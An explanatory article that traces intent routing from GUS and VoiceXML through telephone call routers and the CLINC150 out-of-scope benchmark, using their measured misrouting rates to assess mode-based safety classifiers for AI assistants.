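# What intent routing in older dialogue systems teaches about governing AI assistants by mode

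## What are intent routing and safety by mode?

Intent routing is how computer dialogue systems decide what to do with a request. A designer writes a fixed list of intents, or labels for things a user might want, such as "report a fault", "book a flight" or "set an alarm". A program matches each request to one label, which determines the next step, such as which department takes the call or which software runs. Companies used intent routing on their phone lines, and it later reached homes through voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa.

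Safety by mode applies a similar idea to the conduct of AI assistants. A program labels a request, a conversation or a user, and the label determines the mode, which is a set of rules about what the assistant may do. A question about viruses might get a full answer in one mode and only general remarks in another. Both designs depend heavily on the label, and people have decades of experience with what happens when it is wrong, nearly all of it from the older systems.

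### GUS and its travel form

The usual starting point is GUS ("Genial Understander System"), which Daniel Bobrow and five colleagues, working with Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, described in 1977. It acted as a travel agent for customers who wanted a simple return trip to a single city in California. Its designers deliberately kept the subject narrow so that the program could steer the conversation within the limits of its competence and had to allow for only a small range of customer purposes. They also assumed that the customer would be a "sympathetic and highly cooperative human".

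GUS worked by filling in a form. The field calls the form a frame and each blank in it a slot. Every slot accepts one type of value and comes with a question that the program can put to the user. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, give a frame for air travel that includes these slots:

| Slot | Type of value | Question |
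|---|---|---|
| Origin | city | From what city are you leaving? |
| Destination | city | Where are you going? |
| Departure date | date | What day would you like to leave? |
| Departure time | time | When would you like to leave? |

The form determines the order of the questions. The program asks the question for an empty slot, fills in every slot the answer covers, and skips any question the customer has already answered. If a customer gives both cities, the day and the hour in one answer, the program doesn't ask for them separately. It continues until it has enough information to search for flights.

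Maas (2022), in *Dialog system design*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford, reproduces one of the original GUS bookings. The client began by asking to go to San Diego on May 28, which filled the destination and date slots together. When GUS asked what time he wanted to leave, he said instead that he had to be in San Diego before 10 am, and GUS offered a flight that arrived at 9.15. He asked about the next flight, learned that it got in at 10.00, took the first one and gave his name, Dan Bobrow. GUS confirmed the booking and moved on to the return date. Nobody had mentioned San Jose, where the outbound flight began, so GUS must have filled that slot without asking.

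This is more flexible than it may look. The form still worked when the client answered out of order and asked a question of his own, but everything he wanted had a place on it.

A larger system needs several frames, such as one for flights, one for hotels and one for general questions about fares. The textbook chapter *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems* explains that in a GUS-type system, rules on the slots can carry information between frames, so that a flight's destination becomes the default city for the hotel. The program also has to work out which frame a remark belongs to and switch to it. This routing is needed only when there is more than one frame, and the program can choose the wrong one.

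### From scripts to classifiers

Telephone systems had difficulty recognising the words callers said. Pieraccini and Lubensky (2005), in *Spoken Language Communication with Machines*, date one of the first speech recognisers to 1952, when three scientists at AT&T Bell Laboratories built a machine that recognised sequences of spoken digits. Recognition is easier when the designer knows roughly what the caller will say, and a script is one way to make the caller's answers more predictable. In the simplest scripts, the system asks a fixed series of questions and, as Maas notes, ignores or misinterprets anything that is not a direct answer.

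This style eventually became a web standard. AT&T began work on a markup language for phone dialogues in 1995, and other companies developed their own. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, then published a common version, *Voice Extensible Markup Language (VoiceXML) Version 2.0* (2004). It offers designers two kinds of dialogue. A form collects values, much as a GUS frame does, and a menu presents choices and sends the caller onward according to the one chosen. Each field in a form can have a grammar, which lists the accepted answers. In an early example from the standard, the computer offers a caller coffee, tea, milk or nothing. The caller asks for orange juice, the computer replies that it did not understand and repeats the question, and the caller chooses tea.

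Hand-written rules can also identify an intent. Both textbook chapters give a pattern for setting an alarm that matches "wake me", "wake me up", "set an alarm", "get me up" and a few similar phrases. The pattern would miss "I have to be out of bed by six" unless the designer had thought of that as well. *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems* notes that such rules have high precision, meaning their matches are usually right, but they take time and money to write and can miss many requests.

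Trained classifiers made it easier to handle differences in wording. Developers collect sentences, have people label each with the correct intent, and train a statistical model to assign the same labels to new sentences, instead of writing patterns. Callers can then speak freely, as they could with AT&T's call router, which opened with an open question. The classifier widens the range of phrasings that lead to each intent, but the list of intents stays fixed. Jurafsky and Martin report that commercial developers often still use rules, combined with machine learning.

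According to the same source, the GUS design came into wide commercial use around 2010, with Siri and the other assistants. These had to handle many subjects, so they split the work into stages. They first identified the domain (air travel, alarm clocks, the calendar), then the intent within it, then the slot values. "Wake me tomorrow at 6" becomes domain *alarm clock*, intent *set alarm*, time *6:00 tomorrow*.

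Amazon opened this arrangement to outside developers through "skills", small voice programs that a user calls up by name. Maas maps the vocabulary onto GUS, with a skill corresponding to a set of frames and each intent to one frame. The developer supplies the intents, with slots and sample phrases for each. In an example from Amazon's *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill*, a user asks a trip-planning skill for help getting from Seattle to Portland on Friday. Alexa then passes the developer's program an intent called PlanMyTrip, with the two cities and the date in its slots.

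### One request from start to finish

This example, including its numbers, is invented to show how the whole chain works. A customer calls a phone company and says, "My line has crackled ever since your engineer came, and now I've got a bill for the visit."

A speech recogniser first turns the sound into words and gives its transcription a confidence score. The company can decide how low a score to accept. Microsoft's *Supported Features in VoiceXML Applications* describes such a setting, a number between 0.0 and 1.0. The platform rejects any result that scores below it and reports "nomatch". Suppose that here the recogniser gets the words right.

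The text then goes to an intent classifier. The company has four intents: report a fault, dispute a charge, change plan, close account. The classifier computes a raw score z for each and commonly converts the scores into shares with a formula called softmax:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + exp(z_3) + exp(z_4)]

With raw scores of 2.0, 1.3, 0 and −0.5, the shares are about 58% for a fault, 29% for a disputed charge, 8% for a change of plan and 5% for closing the account. The system chooses "Report a fault" and uses its 58% share as the confidence in that choice.

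Next the system compares the confidence with a threshold. If the company has set the threshold at 50%, the request passes. At 60% the same sentence would have failed, and the caller would have heard the question again or reached a human operator. Some systems make finer distinctions, such as the four-band scheme Jurafsky and Martin describe: reject the sentence, confirm it outright ("Is that correct?"), confirm it in passing by working it into the next question, or go ahead without confirming. Outright confirmation makes mistakes easy to correct, but it is slow and awkward, so designers save it for doubtful cases. Their scheme uses the speech recogniser's confidence, which measures only how well the system caught the words. The system can therefore hear a sentence perfectly, skip confirmation, and still assign the wrong intent.

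The system now sends the call to the fault desk and opens a fault form, with slots for the line number, the kind of noise and a convenient time for an engineer to visit. The form has no slot for the bill, so the customer may well end up with a second visit and a second charge.

### What makes the routing rigid

The trouble in that call came from the design, not a malfunction. The system recognised the words, and "report a fault" was a fair reading of them.

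The list of intents is closed. The softmax shares always add up to 100% over the intents on the list, so even a caller who wants something else, such as to sell the company an old handset, gets a full set of percentages. A threshold can catch the problem if the percentages are evenly spread, but one of them may happen to be high. The list can be made longer, but each new intent needs a working action behind it. Maas describes GoButler, one of a wave of start-ups between about 2013 and 2017 that offered to do anything a customer asked for by text. Human operators did the work at first, and the plan was to automate most of it with the data this produced, but there wasn't enough. The software understood simple requests fairly well, but carrying them out was often complicated and needed a person, and the wave ended up producing assistants for narrow domains. Platforms can also limit the number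 of intents, as Amazon does by allowing 250 in a skill.

The standard classifier also assigns each request only one of n domains and one of n intents. The customer with the crackling line had two complaints, and the 29% score for a disputed charge correctly indicated that the sentence was also about money. The system used that score to lower its confidence in the top-scoring label, then discarded it.

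The system also makes this choice early. The domain and intent determine which frame it fills, so the slot values only make sense relative to that choice. If "Wake me tomorrow at 6" goes to the calendar, the system can extract the time correctly but put it into a meeting instead of an alarm. Similarly, in phone scripts that follow the W3C standard, a caller is always in exactly one dialogue, and moving to another discards the values the old one collected unless the designer stored them at a higher level. A caller who leaves the wrong form may therefore have to start again.

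Finally, later steps have little information for detecting a wrong label. The trip-planning program receives PlanMyTrip, Seattle, Portland and a date. If the user had instead wanted to know whether Friday's train was running, nothing in those values would show that. Amazon describes the conversation that follows as tied to a specific intent and continuing until the user has filled and confirmed all the slots that intent needs.

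These problems are matters of degree, and designers knew about them. GUS could switch frames. The W3C standard lets a designer keep the grammars of other dialogues active, so a caller can jump to one of them by saying the right phrase. Amazon lets developers require the user to confirm the whole intent before anything happens. These devices help, but they depend on a designer who foresaw the particular jump, or on a user who notices the mistake and has a chance to object.

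### The same chain with permissions at the end

Safety by mode is a safety design in which an assistant's permitted behaviour depends on the selected mode. Often a safety classifier, a separate AI system that judges whether a request or an answer belongs to a restricted area, selects the mode. Anthropic's Claude Fable currently uses such classifiers. Suppose a user asks, "Which cleaning products give off poisonous gas if you mix them?" An illustrative system might treat this question as follows, shown alongside the earlier phone call.

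| Step | Phone router | Safety by mode |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "My line has crackled ever since…" | "Which cleaning products give off…" |
| Label | report a fault | toxic chemicals |
| Confidence | 58%, above the threshold of 50% | 70%, above the threshold of 50% |
| Result of the label | destination: the fault desk | permitted behaviour: general safety advice only |
| Action | open the fault form | answer without naming the products |

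The main difference, shown in the fourth row, is that a router determines where a request goes, while a mode determines what the assistant may do about it. A system can do both at once with a fallback, which restricts the answer by sending a flagged request to a different model, usually a less capable or more cautious one.

The question about cleaning products is what specialists call a dual-use request, because the same wording could serve a legitimate purpose or a harmful one. Most people who ask it presumably just want to clean a bathroom. The restricted answer can leave them at risk, because it omits the names of the products they need to keep apart. They may also find it hard to tell that they are in the wrong mode. A caller sent to the wrong desk hears somebody talking about the wrong thing, but a user in the wrong mode may see only a vague reply in the same window as before.

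People set some modes deliberately. A parent can switch on a children's setting, and an operator (a business that builds a product on an AI model), such as a hospital, can set its product up for clinicians from the start. Whoever chose the mode knows it exists and can normally change it. These modes fail in much the same way as other preference settings, for example when an adult forgets to turn off a children's setting. Other modes are inferred. A classifier selects the rules based on the message, the conversation so far or signs of who is typing, and the user isn't asked.

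Phone systems also had both kinds. Some callers chose a destination themselves, for example by pressing 2 for faults, while others described the problem in a sentence and a classifier picked the destination. The record of classifier routing is the one relevant to inferred modes, and from here on "safety by mode" refers only to inferred modes.

### Names for the errors

Misrouting means sending a request to a destination or mode that does not fit it. Safety classifiers can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier flags, as when a spam filter sends a dentist's reminder to the junk folder. A false negative is a harmful request that the classifier misses, as when the filter lets a fake bank notice into the inbox.

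A rejection threshold is the confidence below which a system declines to choose an intent and asks again or hands over. Similarly, a railway clerk who can't tell whether a passenger said Newport or Newquay asks the passenger to repeat it before selling a ticket. A higher threshold means fewer tickets to the wrong town, but more passengers have to repeat themselves, including some the clerk had heard correctly.

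Safety classifiers also have thresholds, but theirs usually mark the score above which a request counts as restricted. If developers lower the threshold, the classifier catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it has the opposite effect. No threshold can separate the two perfectly if the classifier sees only the words, because two people who type the same dual-use request get the same score even when only one of them intends harm.

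An out-of-scope request matches none of the system's intents, such as a call to a cinema's booking line to ask whether anybody has handed in an umbrella. A phone router can use a threshold to catch such calls and pass them to a human operator. But a safety classifier whose only labels are "restricted" and "ordinary" has to give every message one of the two, including kinds of request that nobody had in mind when they wrote the definitions.

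## How often did the older systems misroute people?

In published tests on recognised speech, telephone call routers mislabelled roughly 10% to 40% of the requests they accepted. A smaller share of callers reached the wrong desk, because some systems checked the label with the caller first. The figures come from a few telephone companies and a bank, mostly between 1997 and 2007.

### Two routers that learned from callers

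AT&T's researchers wanted a computer to route callers by their answers to the human operators' greeting, "How may I help you?" In *How May I Help You?*, Gorin, Riccardi and Wright (1999) aimed for a machine that would act on what people actually say rather than what its designers would like them to say. They started from 10,000 spoken transactions between customers and operators. *A Spoken Language System for Automated Call Routing*, by Riccardi, Gorin and colleagues, describes how labellers transcribed the caller's first utterance in each transaction and marked it with one of 14 call types or "other". The researchers used 8,000 transactions for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for testing. Callers' answers averaged 19 words.

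The training program found the useful phrases by counting. Gorin, Wright and colleagues, in *Semantic Information Processing of Spoken Language*, call its measure salience, meaning how much information a phrase carries for the task. In an invented example, 8% of all callers want an area code, but 90% of those who say "the area code for" do. That phrase is salient because hearing it makes the request much more likely. "I would like to" isn't, because people say it whatever they are asking for. Nobody has to list the phrases by hand, and some look odd. Chu-Carroll and Carpenter, in *Vector-Based Natural Language Call Routing*, mention "it on my credit", presumably from callers who wanted to charge something to a credit card.

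For each new call, the router searched the recogniser's output for salient fragments and used them to rank the two most likely call types. The recogniser got only about half the words right, but the classifier needed just a few of them. The router could also reject a call and pass it to a person. The researchers plotted accuracy against false rejections, which are calls that fit a call type but that the router rejected.

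Chu-Carroll and Carpenter read two points off AT&T's best published curve. On recognised speech, the router got 78% of accepted calls right when it rejected 12%, and 83% when it rejected 40%. On transcripts, which show how the classifier performed without speech recognition errors, it got 84% right at 10% rejection and 94% at 40%. A wrong label was not always final, because a later dialogue program in AT&T's design could sort out misunderstandings with the caller.

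AT&T then tried the method on customer care, where people rang about bills and calling plans. These callers used 39 words on average, twice as many as before. About 12% of them asked for more than one thing, roughly six times the earlier share, and 26% fitted none of the 19 call types, up from 12%. Even so, Gorin and colleagues reported over 90% correct from speech, at a false rejection rate of 30%. Better speech recognition may be part of the reason, since the researchers had adapted this recogniser to real callers, whereas the one in the 1997 tests was trained on people reading aloud.

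Before building the bank call router they described in 1999, Chu-Carroll and Carpenter studied about 4,500 calls to the bank's human operators. About 73% of callers described something they wanted to do, 21% named a department, and 6% made less direct requests, such as a caller who said a friend had passed on the number and mentioned something about buying cars. The researchers planned to leave the indirect requests to human operators. Their router also covered only the 23 departments, out of nearly 100, that had received more than ten calls in the sample.

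1. They pooled everything callers had said on the way to one department into a single document, which turned 3,753 calls into 23 documents.
2. They reduced words to their roots, so that "going" and "went" both became "go". They deleted hesitations such as "uh" and blanked out more than 1,200 words, such as "the" and "morning", that don't help to tell departments apart.
3. They kept single words that occurred at least twice, and pairs and triples that occurred at least three times. This left 757 terms.
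4. They counted how often each term occurred in each document, scaled the counts so that common terms didn't swamp the rest, and multiplied them by log(23/d), where d is the number of departments whose callers used the term. A term that every department's callers used gets log 1, which is zero. "Stop payment" came up only in calls to deposit services, so it counted for a lot.

Each department is now a list of numbers, or vector, which the router treats as a direction in space. It turns a new request into a vector too, and measures how well the two directions agree by the cosine of the angle between them:

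cosine = (sum of the products of matching numbers) / (length of one vector × length of the other)

The result is 1 when the request and department vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they share no terms. The toy example below uses three terms and invented weights. Consumer Lending handles new loans and Loan Services handles existing ones.

| | "new" | "existing" | "car loan" |
|---|---|---|---|
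| Consumer Lending | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Loan Services | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Request: "a new car loan" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Request: "car loans please" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The vectors for both departments have length √(4² + 3²) = 5, and the vector for the new car loan request has length √2 ≈ 1.41. The request's cosine is (4 + 3)/(5 × 1.41) ≈ 0.99 with Consumer Lending and 3/(5 × 1.41) ≈ 0.42 with Loan Services, so the call goes to Consumer Lending. "Car loans please" scores 3/5 = 0.6 with both, so the router has no basis for choosing between them.

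In the full system, some departments needed a closer match than others before a route was likely to be right, so the researchers fitted a separate curve for each department to convert its cosines into confidence scores. For "I am calling to apply for a new car loan", Consumer Lending had a cosine of 0.979 and a confidence of 0.913, and no other department scored above 0.07. If only one department passed the threshold of 0.2, the router sent the call there. If none did, the call went to an operator, and if several did, the router tried to generate a question for the caller.

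The router did this by looking for terms that would pull the request towards one of the candidates, as "new" and "existing" would in the toy example. When a caller said only "loans please", it found 60 such terms and kept the 27 that formed a known phrase with "loan". Of these, 18 would have settled the route. Eleven of the 18 had "loan" as their main noun, so the router asked, "for what type of loan?" If the caller answered "car loan", two departments were still possible, so the router next asked whether it was an existing loan.

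The researchers estimated overall performance by combining a test of the routing on 389 calls with a test of the questions on 157 ambiguous ones. On transcripts, the router sent 84.2% of calls to the right place, 5.6% to the wrong place and 10.2% to an operator. On recognised speech, it sent 80.8% to the right place, 9.9% to the wrong place and 9.3% to an operator, so about 11% of the calls it routed without an operator went wrong. The true figure was probably higher, because the researchers tested the questions only on transcripts, and speech recognition can also get the answers wrong.

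The 157 ambiguous calls give a good idea of how much the router's questions helped. The router sent 52 of these calls to a department without asking anything, and misrouted 12 of them (23%). It recognised the other 105 as ambiguous. It routed 63 of those, only three of them wrongly, but could not route the remaining 42 and passed them to an operator.

### Wrong routes and rejected calls

A company can reduce misrouted calls by raising the rejection threshold, but it then has to pay people to take more calls. Kuo and Lee (2001) measured this tradeoff in *A Portability Study on Natural Language Call Steering*, after adapting the bank router to handle UK operator calls. Callers rang about faulty lines, alarm calls and money lost in payphones. Kuo and Lee sorted the calls into 15 classes, including "other", and used about 7,400 for training and 1,000 for testing.

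The move itself caused errors. The list of words to blank out came from the bank, and it covered every word of "hi can i have the time please". With that list, the router misclassified 40.4% of transcribed calls. Dropping the list and using only single words reduced the error rate to 29.5%. Discriminative training, which adjusts the weights so that the right class scores above its closest rivals, reduced it further to 21.9%. On recognised speech, the error rate was still 34.5%.

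Kuo and Lee then let the improved router reject doubtful calls. On transcripts, it misrouted about 18% of accepted calls when the false rejection rate was 10%, and 13% when the false rejection rate was 20%. On recognised speech, it misrouted 28% of accepted calls at the 20% rate. The table uses these results and AT&T's to give rough outcomes for 100 callers, excluding people whose requests fit no category.

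| Test | Sent to a person | Right route | Wrong route |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, speech | 12 | 69 | 19 |
| AT&T, speech, more cautious | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| UK operator, transcripts | 10 | 74 | 16 |
| UK operator, transcripts, more cautious | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| UK operator, speech | 20 | 58 | 22 |

The more cautious AT&T setting turned away 28 extra callers, about 19 of whom would have been routed correctly. That is two in three, not much lower than the router's usual accuracy of 78%, so its confidence scores were only moderately good at identifying doubtful calls. The UK router did better on transcripts, where only about four of the ten extra rejected calls would have been routed correctly.

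How cautious a router should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose handing a call to a person causes a loss of R, a wrong route causes a loss of M, and the confidence p accurately estimates the chance that the label is right. Going ahead then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × M, so handing the call over is better whenever p is below 1 − R/M. The threshold should be 50% if a wrong route is twice as bad as a handover, and 75% if it is four times as bad.

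The assumption about p is the weak point. When the bank router worked from recognised speech instead of transcripts, its wrong routes rose from 5.6% to 9.9%, yet its rejections fell slightly. Recognition errors made the router less accurate without making it less confident, and a threshold can't catch such mistakes.

Confirmation offers a way round part of the trade. Durston, Farrell and colleagues (2001), in *OASIS Natural Language Call Steering Trial*, tested a router on 725 live calls to an operator centre in Leicester over two days in October 2000. The callers were expecting an ordinary operator. The recogniser got about half their words right, and the results for their first real request were poor:

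| First request | Share |
|---|---|
| Right service | 40.8% |
| Wrong service | 28.6% |
| Rightly rejected | 13.1% |
| Wrongly rejected | 17.5% |

Although 41% of the labels the system accepted were wrong, fewer than 3% of requests ended in the wrong service, because the system nearly always asked the caller to confirm. Only 0.7% of requests went to the wrong service without giving the caller a chance to object. In about another 2%, the caller agreed to the wrong suggestion, mostly without listening to it or understanding it.

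By the trial's percentages, roughly a third of these callers got the right service from the machine, about 60% ended up with an operator, and most of the others hung up. The system treated any doubt about the caller's "yes" as a "no", and even when it suggested the right service, only 59% of calls ended successfully.

### Categories that kept changing

The largest of these systems belonged to TeliaSonera, the biggest telephone company in the Nordic and Baltic region. *Multi-slot semantics for natural-language call routing systems* (Boye and Wirén, 2007) describes the router the company launched in 2006 to replace a touch-tone menu. Its customer care department handled about 14 million requests a year, on everything from fixed lines to digital television. The router sorted requests into 123 categories with 85% accuracy. In experiments, the same technology reached 80% accuracy with 1,500 categories.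 Both versions were trained on 60,000 utterances.

With twelve times as many categories, accuracy fell by only five percentage points. Most of the extra categories were probably rare, which would help explain the small drop, because common requests would still dominate the average.

For comparison, Boye and Wirén also built a classifier by hand. It had about 3,000 rules, took about five person-weeks to build, and labelled 67% of 2,300 test utterances correctly. Given "I want to order a new SIM card", one rule matched "order" and another matched "SIM card". A third rule completed the label by linking SIM cards to mobile phones. Boye and Wirén thought rules might still be good enough for simpler subjects, or for an early prototype with no training data.

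Keeping the categories up to date was a bigger problem than telling them apart. TeliaSonera kept adding, removing, splitting and merging its automated services, and new products and reorganisations changed which staff handled which requests. If a training label names a department, a reorganisation makes the label wrong. Somebody then has to relabel callers' old sentences, and if they do it inconsistently, the classifier gets worse.

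The designers therefore separated what the caller said from how the company handled it. They labelled what the caller said with three parts: a product family, an intention and an object. The SIM card request became (mobile telephony, order, SIM card). A second set of categories specified the action, either routing the call or asking a question, and a mapping connected the two sets. After a reorganisation, the company could change the mapping without relabelling the sentences.

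The three parts also made labelling manageable, because a labeller had to remember only 210 items: 10 families, about 30 intentions and about 170 objects. These could form some 51,000 combinations. Rules excluded about 80% of them as nonsense, such as a SIM card for a fixed line, which left about 10,000. Only about 1,500 of those had turned up in real calls.

Any part could also be "unknown". A caller who said only "Broadband" got (broadband, unknown, unknown), and the system had a prewritten question for that case. Other values covered likely ambiguities, such as "telephony" for callers who didn't say whether they meant a fixed or a mobile phone. Boye and Wirén preferred to write these questions in advance rather than generate them automatically, as the bank router did, because they doubted that generated questions would always make sense.

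If all 14 million yearly requests had gone through the classifier at 85% accuracy, about 2.1 million would have received a wrong label. Not all of those would have been misrouted. When a caller wants technical support for broadband and the classifier identifies only "broadband", the system can still ask a sensible next question. Scoring every label as right or wrong hides this, so Boye and Wirén proposed scoring each part of the label separately.

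A call can also be misrouted when its label is correct. In one sample dialogue, the caller first says "Fixed telephony", which the system labels correctly. Asked for more detail, the caller says, "I can't use my broadband while I'm speaking on the phone." A router that acted on the first answer would have been counted as correct, but it would probably have sent the call to the wrong people.

### Why the percentages don't line up

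Chu-Carroll and Carpenter compared their router with AT&T's on recognised speech. Theirs was 92% correct at a 3% rejection rate, while AT&T's was 78% correct at 12%. But the bank's recogniser got about 23% of words wrong, and AT&T's got about half wrong. They acknowledged that the comparison didn't account for this difference or for how easily requests for different destinations could be confused. Kuo and Lee gave the same warning about their UK results, because the operator's classes were much easier to confuse than the bank's departments.

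The 92% also uses a generous definition of "correct", which includes cases where the router was still undecided between several departments but the right one was among them. When it had to settle on a single department, it was right on 89% of the calls it routed. In the Leicester trial, the error rate varies much more with the definition. The system classified 53.9% of first requests correctly, including the ones it was right to reject. About 46% were therefore misclassified, while 29% got the wrong service label and fewer than 3% ended in the wrong service.

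The bank's answer key also came from people. The "correct" department for an ambiguous call was the one the human operator had chosen, and Chu-Carroll and Carpenter note that operators also guess when a request is unclear. A router that copied an operator's bad guess would have been marked correct. For all these reasons, a ten-point gap between two companies' systems means little. Comparisons within one test, such as the bank's 5.6% and 9.9%, are much safer.

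### Callers who never reached an agent

Most of these tests begin when a caller speaks to the router and end when the router picks a label. A company running a router needs to know how many people ended up in the wrong place. Companies often measure this with statistics from each pool of agents, such as how many calls they had to transfer. In Speech Technology's *Lessons Learned from Deploying Natural Language Call Routing*, Bernhard Suhm of BBN Technologies, which sold speech routers, argued that these statistics miss routing problems that arise before any agent answers.

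Agents' records can understate misrouting because they leave out callers who hang up before reaching an agent. Suppose 1,000 people call, 800 reach an agent, and the agents transfer 80 of them. The misrouting rate in the agents' records is 10%. If 100 of the other 200 callers hung up after being misrouted, the rate among all callers is 18%.

To measure misrouting, BBN recorded whole calls, from the first prompt to the end of the conversation with the agent. The patent *Apparatus and method for analyzing routing of calls* (Peterson, Godfrey and Suhm) describes the procedure. People listen to the recordings and note what the caller and agent discussed, while a program reconstructs the call's path through the automated system. A table then compares where callers went with where they should have gone. The work is slow, and people still have to guess what callers wanted if they hung up before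 explaining.

Recordings of this kind revealed a failure that would not have shown up in an agent's transfer count. One of BBN's clients had built a spoken service for ordering telephone directories. Just under 1% of callers wanted a directory, but only 0.1% of calls reached the service, because it was behind a complicated menu.

AT&T's figures are also different for whole conversations. *Dialogue Systems*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, reports that 64% of 4,774 dialogues with "How may I help you?" completed the caller's task. In the rest, the caller hung up, a person had to step in, or the system completed the wrong task.

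In 2002, Suhm and six colleagues presented the best field comparison of a speech router with touch-tone menus. According to Human Factors International's *Cool stuff and UX resources*, they collected data from 95,904 callers who used a touch-tone menu and 3,759 whom the company had randomly assigned to a speech router. The speech router categorised 78% of requests correctly. The 70–75% given for touch-tone is the typical rate for a well-designed menu, so the small difference isn't a controlled result.

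The difference in participation was larger. The spoken question was answered by 88.5% of callers, but only 75.1% made a choice from the menu, and the rest pressed zero at once. Multiplying these shares by the accuracy figures gives at most 69% of all callers correctly sorted by speech, compared with 53–56% by touch-tone. The speech router was also faster, averaging 16.5 seconds compared with 35.9. At Telecom New Zealand, more than 55% of callers were pressing zero to escape the menu, according to Speech Technology's *Telecom New Zealand Gets Its Self Service in Ship Shape*, so an error rate for those who stayed would have covered fewer than half of callers.

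Natarajan, Prasad and colleagues (2002), in *Speech-enabled natural language call routing*, reported that BBN's product could cut misrouted calls by 28% on one call centre's real traffic and save two to four minutes per call. Both of these favourable results came from BBN's own staff. The touch-tone study is the more convincing of the two because it selected callers at random.

Errors were also very unevenly spread among callers. Suhm's *Design Techniques to Increase Robustness of Telephone Speech User Interfaces* describes a BBN field trial in which 16% of callers either said nothing at the opening question or gave an answer the system couldn't classify. They then heard a second prompt with examples of what to say. The system rejected 39% of the replies to this prompt, compared with 14% the first time, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 68%. Only about one in five of these callers reached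 the right place. Suhm suggests that many of them were on noisy lines or had strong accents, so asking again didn't remove the cause.

Callers with unusual requests did badly too. Suhm's article in Speech Technology plots the accuracy of a live router with more than 40 call reasons. For nearly all of the ten most common reasons, the router was right at least half the time, but its accuracy on rare ones could be very low. Suhm advised designers not to worry about low-value distinctions, since a general agent could always take those calls.

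## What happened to requests that fit no category?

Older systems often assigned these requests to a category anyway. In a 2019 test, the most accurate of seven intent classifiers got 96% of supported requests right but recognised only 52% of unsupported ones. Large language models do far better on the same test, but they still have trouble with unsupported requests that closely resemble supported ones.

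### Why a classifier always finds a match

Softmax divides 100% of the probability among the listed intents, even when a request fits none of them. Training on known intents doesn't correct this, because the classifier learns which words favour one intent over another, but not how to tell whether a request fits any of them.

Suppose a bank's assistant has three intents: check a balance, transfer money and report a lost card. The raw scores below are invented.

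| Request | Raw scores (balance, transfer, lost card) | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| "How much is in my savings account?" | 6, 3, 2 | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% |
| "How much is a ticket to Leeds?" | 1, −2, −3 | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% |
| "Will it rain tomorrow?" | 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 39.1%, 32.0%, 28.9% |

A 50% threshold catches the question about rain, because none of its words strongly favours any intent, but it misses the request about the train ticket. "How much" was common in the training examples about balances and rare in the others, so it puts "balance" three points ahead, and no other word in the sentence offsets that lead.

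The ticket question gets exactly the same shares as the savings question because softmax depends only on the gaps between scores. Adding 5 to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by e⁵, which cancels out. So the 93.6% is the chance that the customer wants a balance, assuming they want one of the three things on the list. The ticket question's lower raw scores are an unreliable sign that this assumption is wrong, because training only increases the right intent's share and doesn't fix how high the raw scores should be.

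In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) tested a banking classifier that supported questions about how much a bill was, but not about when it was due. They took a request asking what day a water bill was due and blanked out "need", "know", "pay" and "bill", words that the two kinds of question often share. Little more than "what day" and "my water" remained, but the classifier still labelled it a question about the size of a bill, with 84% confidence.

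### The CLINC150 test

Before 2019, most public test sets contained only requests that belonged to some intent, so researchers couldn't use them to measure how systems handled requests that fit none. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) created a dataset for this purpose, which they presented in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. They worked at Clinc, a conversational AI company, and other researchers later named the dataset CLINC150.

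The dataset has 150 intents in 10 domains, such as banking, travel, cooking and small talk. Crowd workers wrote the requests, and each intent has 100 for training, 20 for tuning and 30 for testing. The dataset also includes 1,200 out-of-scope requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom". Of these, 100 are for training, 100 for tuning and 1,000 for testing.

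Some of the out-of-scope requests were workers' mistakes, written for one of the 150 intents but not matching any of them. Workers wrote others in response to prompts on topics the researchers found on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69% of the requests written for those prompts were out of scope, so somebody who knew all 150 intents had to check them.

The researchers compared seven classifiers. FastText, a support vector machine (SVM) and a convolutional neural network (CNN) worked from words and short phrases. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, used ready-made numerical summaries of whole sentences. BERT, a larger network, had already learned much about language by predicting missing words. The other two, Rasa and Google's DialogFlow, were platforms for building assistants.

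They also tried three ways of spotting out-of-scope requests:

- **Extra class:** train a 151st intent on examples of out-of-scope requests.
- **Threshold:** reject a request if the classifier's confidence is too low, as the call routers did.
- **Yes-or-no classifier:** first decide whether the request is in scope, then choose an intent only if it is.

In the table, the first number in each pair is in-scope accuracy, the percentage of supported requests that got the right intent. The second is out-of-scope recall, the percentage of unsupported requests that the system recognised as unsupported.

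| Classifier | Extra class | Threshold | Yes-or-no classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 89.0 / 9.7 | 88.6 / 28.3 | 88.1 / 22.7 |
| SVM | 91.0 / 14.5 | 88.2 / 18.0 | 88.4 / 32.2 |
| CNN | 91.2 / 18.9 | 90.9 / 30.9 | 89.8 / 25.6 |
| DialogFlow | 91.7 / 14.0 | 90.8 / 26.7 | 84.7 / 37.3 |
| Rasa | 91.5 / 45.3 | 90.9 / 31.2 | 87.5 / 37.7 |
| MLP | 93.5 / 47.4 | 93.4 / 49.1 | 90.1 / 52.8 |
| BERT | 96.9 / 40.3 | 96.2 / 52.3 | 94.4 / 46.5 |

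The yes-or-no classifiers had 250 out-of-scope training examples, compared with 100 for the extra class, so the columns aren't perfectly comparable. But the gap between the two numbers is large in every cell. With a threshold, BERT mislabelled about 170 of the 4,500 supported test requests and gave an intent to 477 of the 1,000 unsupported ones. Unsupported requests were less than a fifth of the test set but accounted for nearly three-quarters of its mistakes. Larson and colleagues considered mistakes on unsupported requests worse, because the user gets a completely wrong response, while someone whose supported request is rejected can usually try again.

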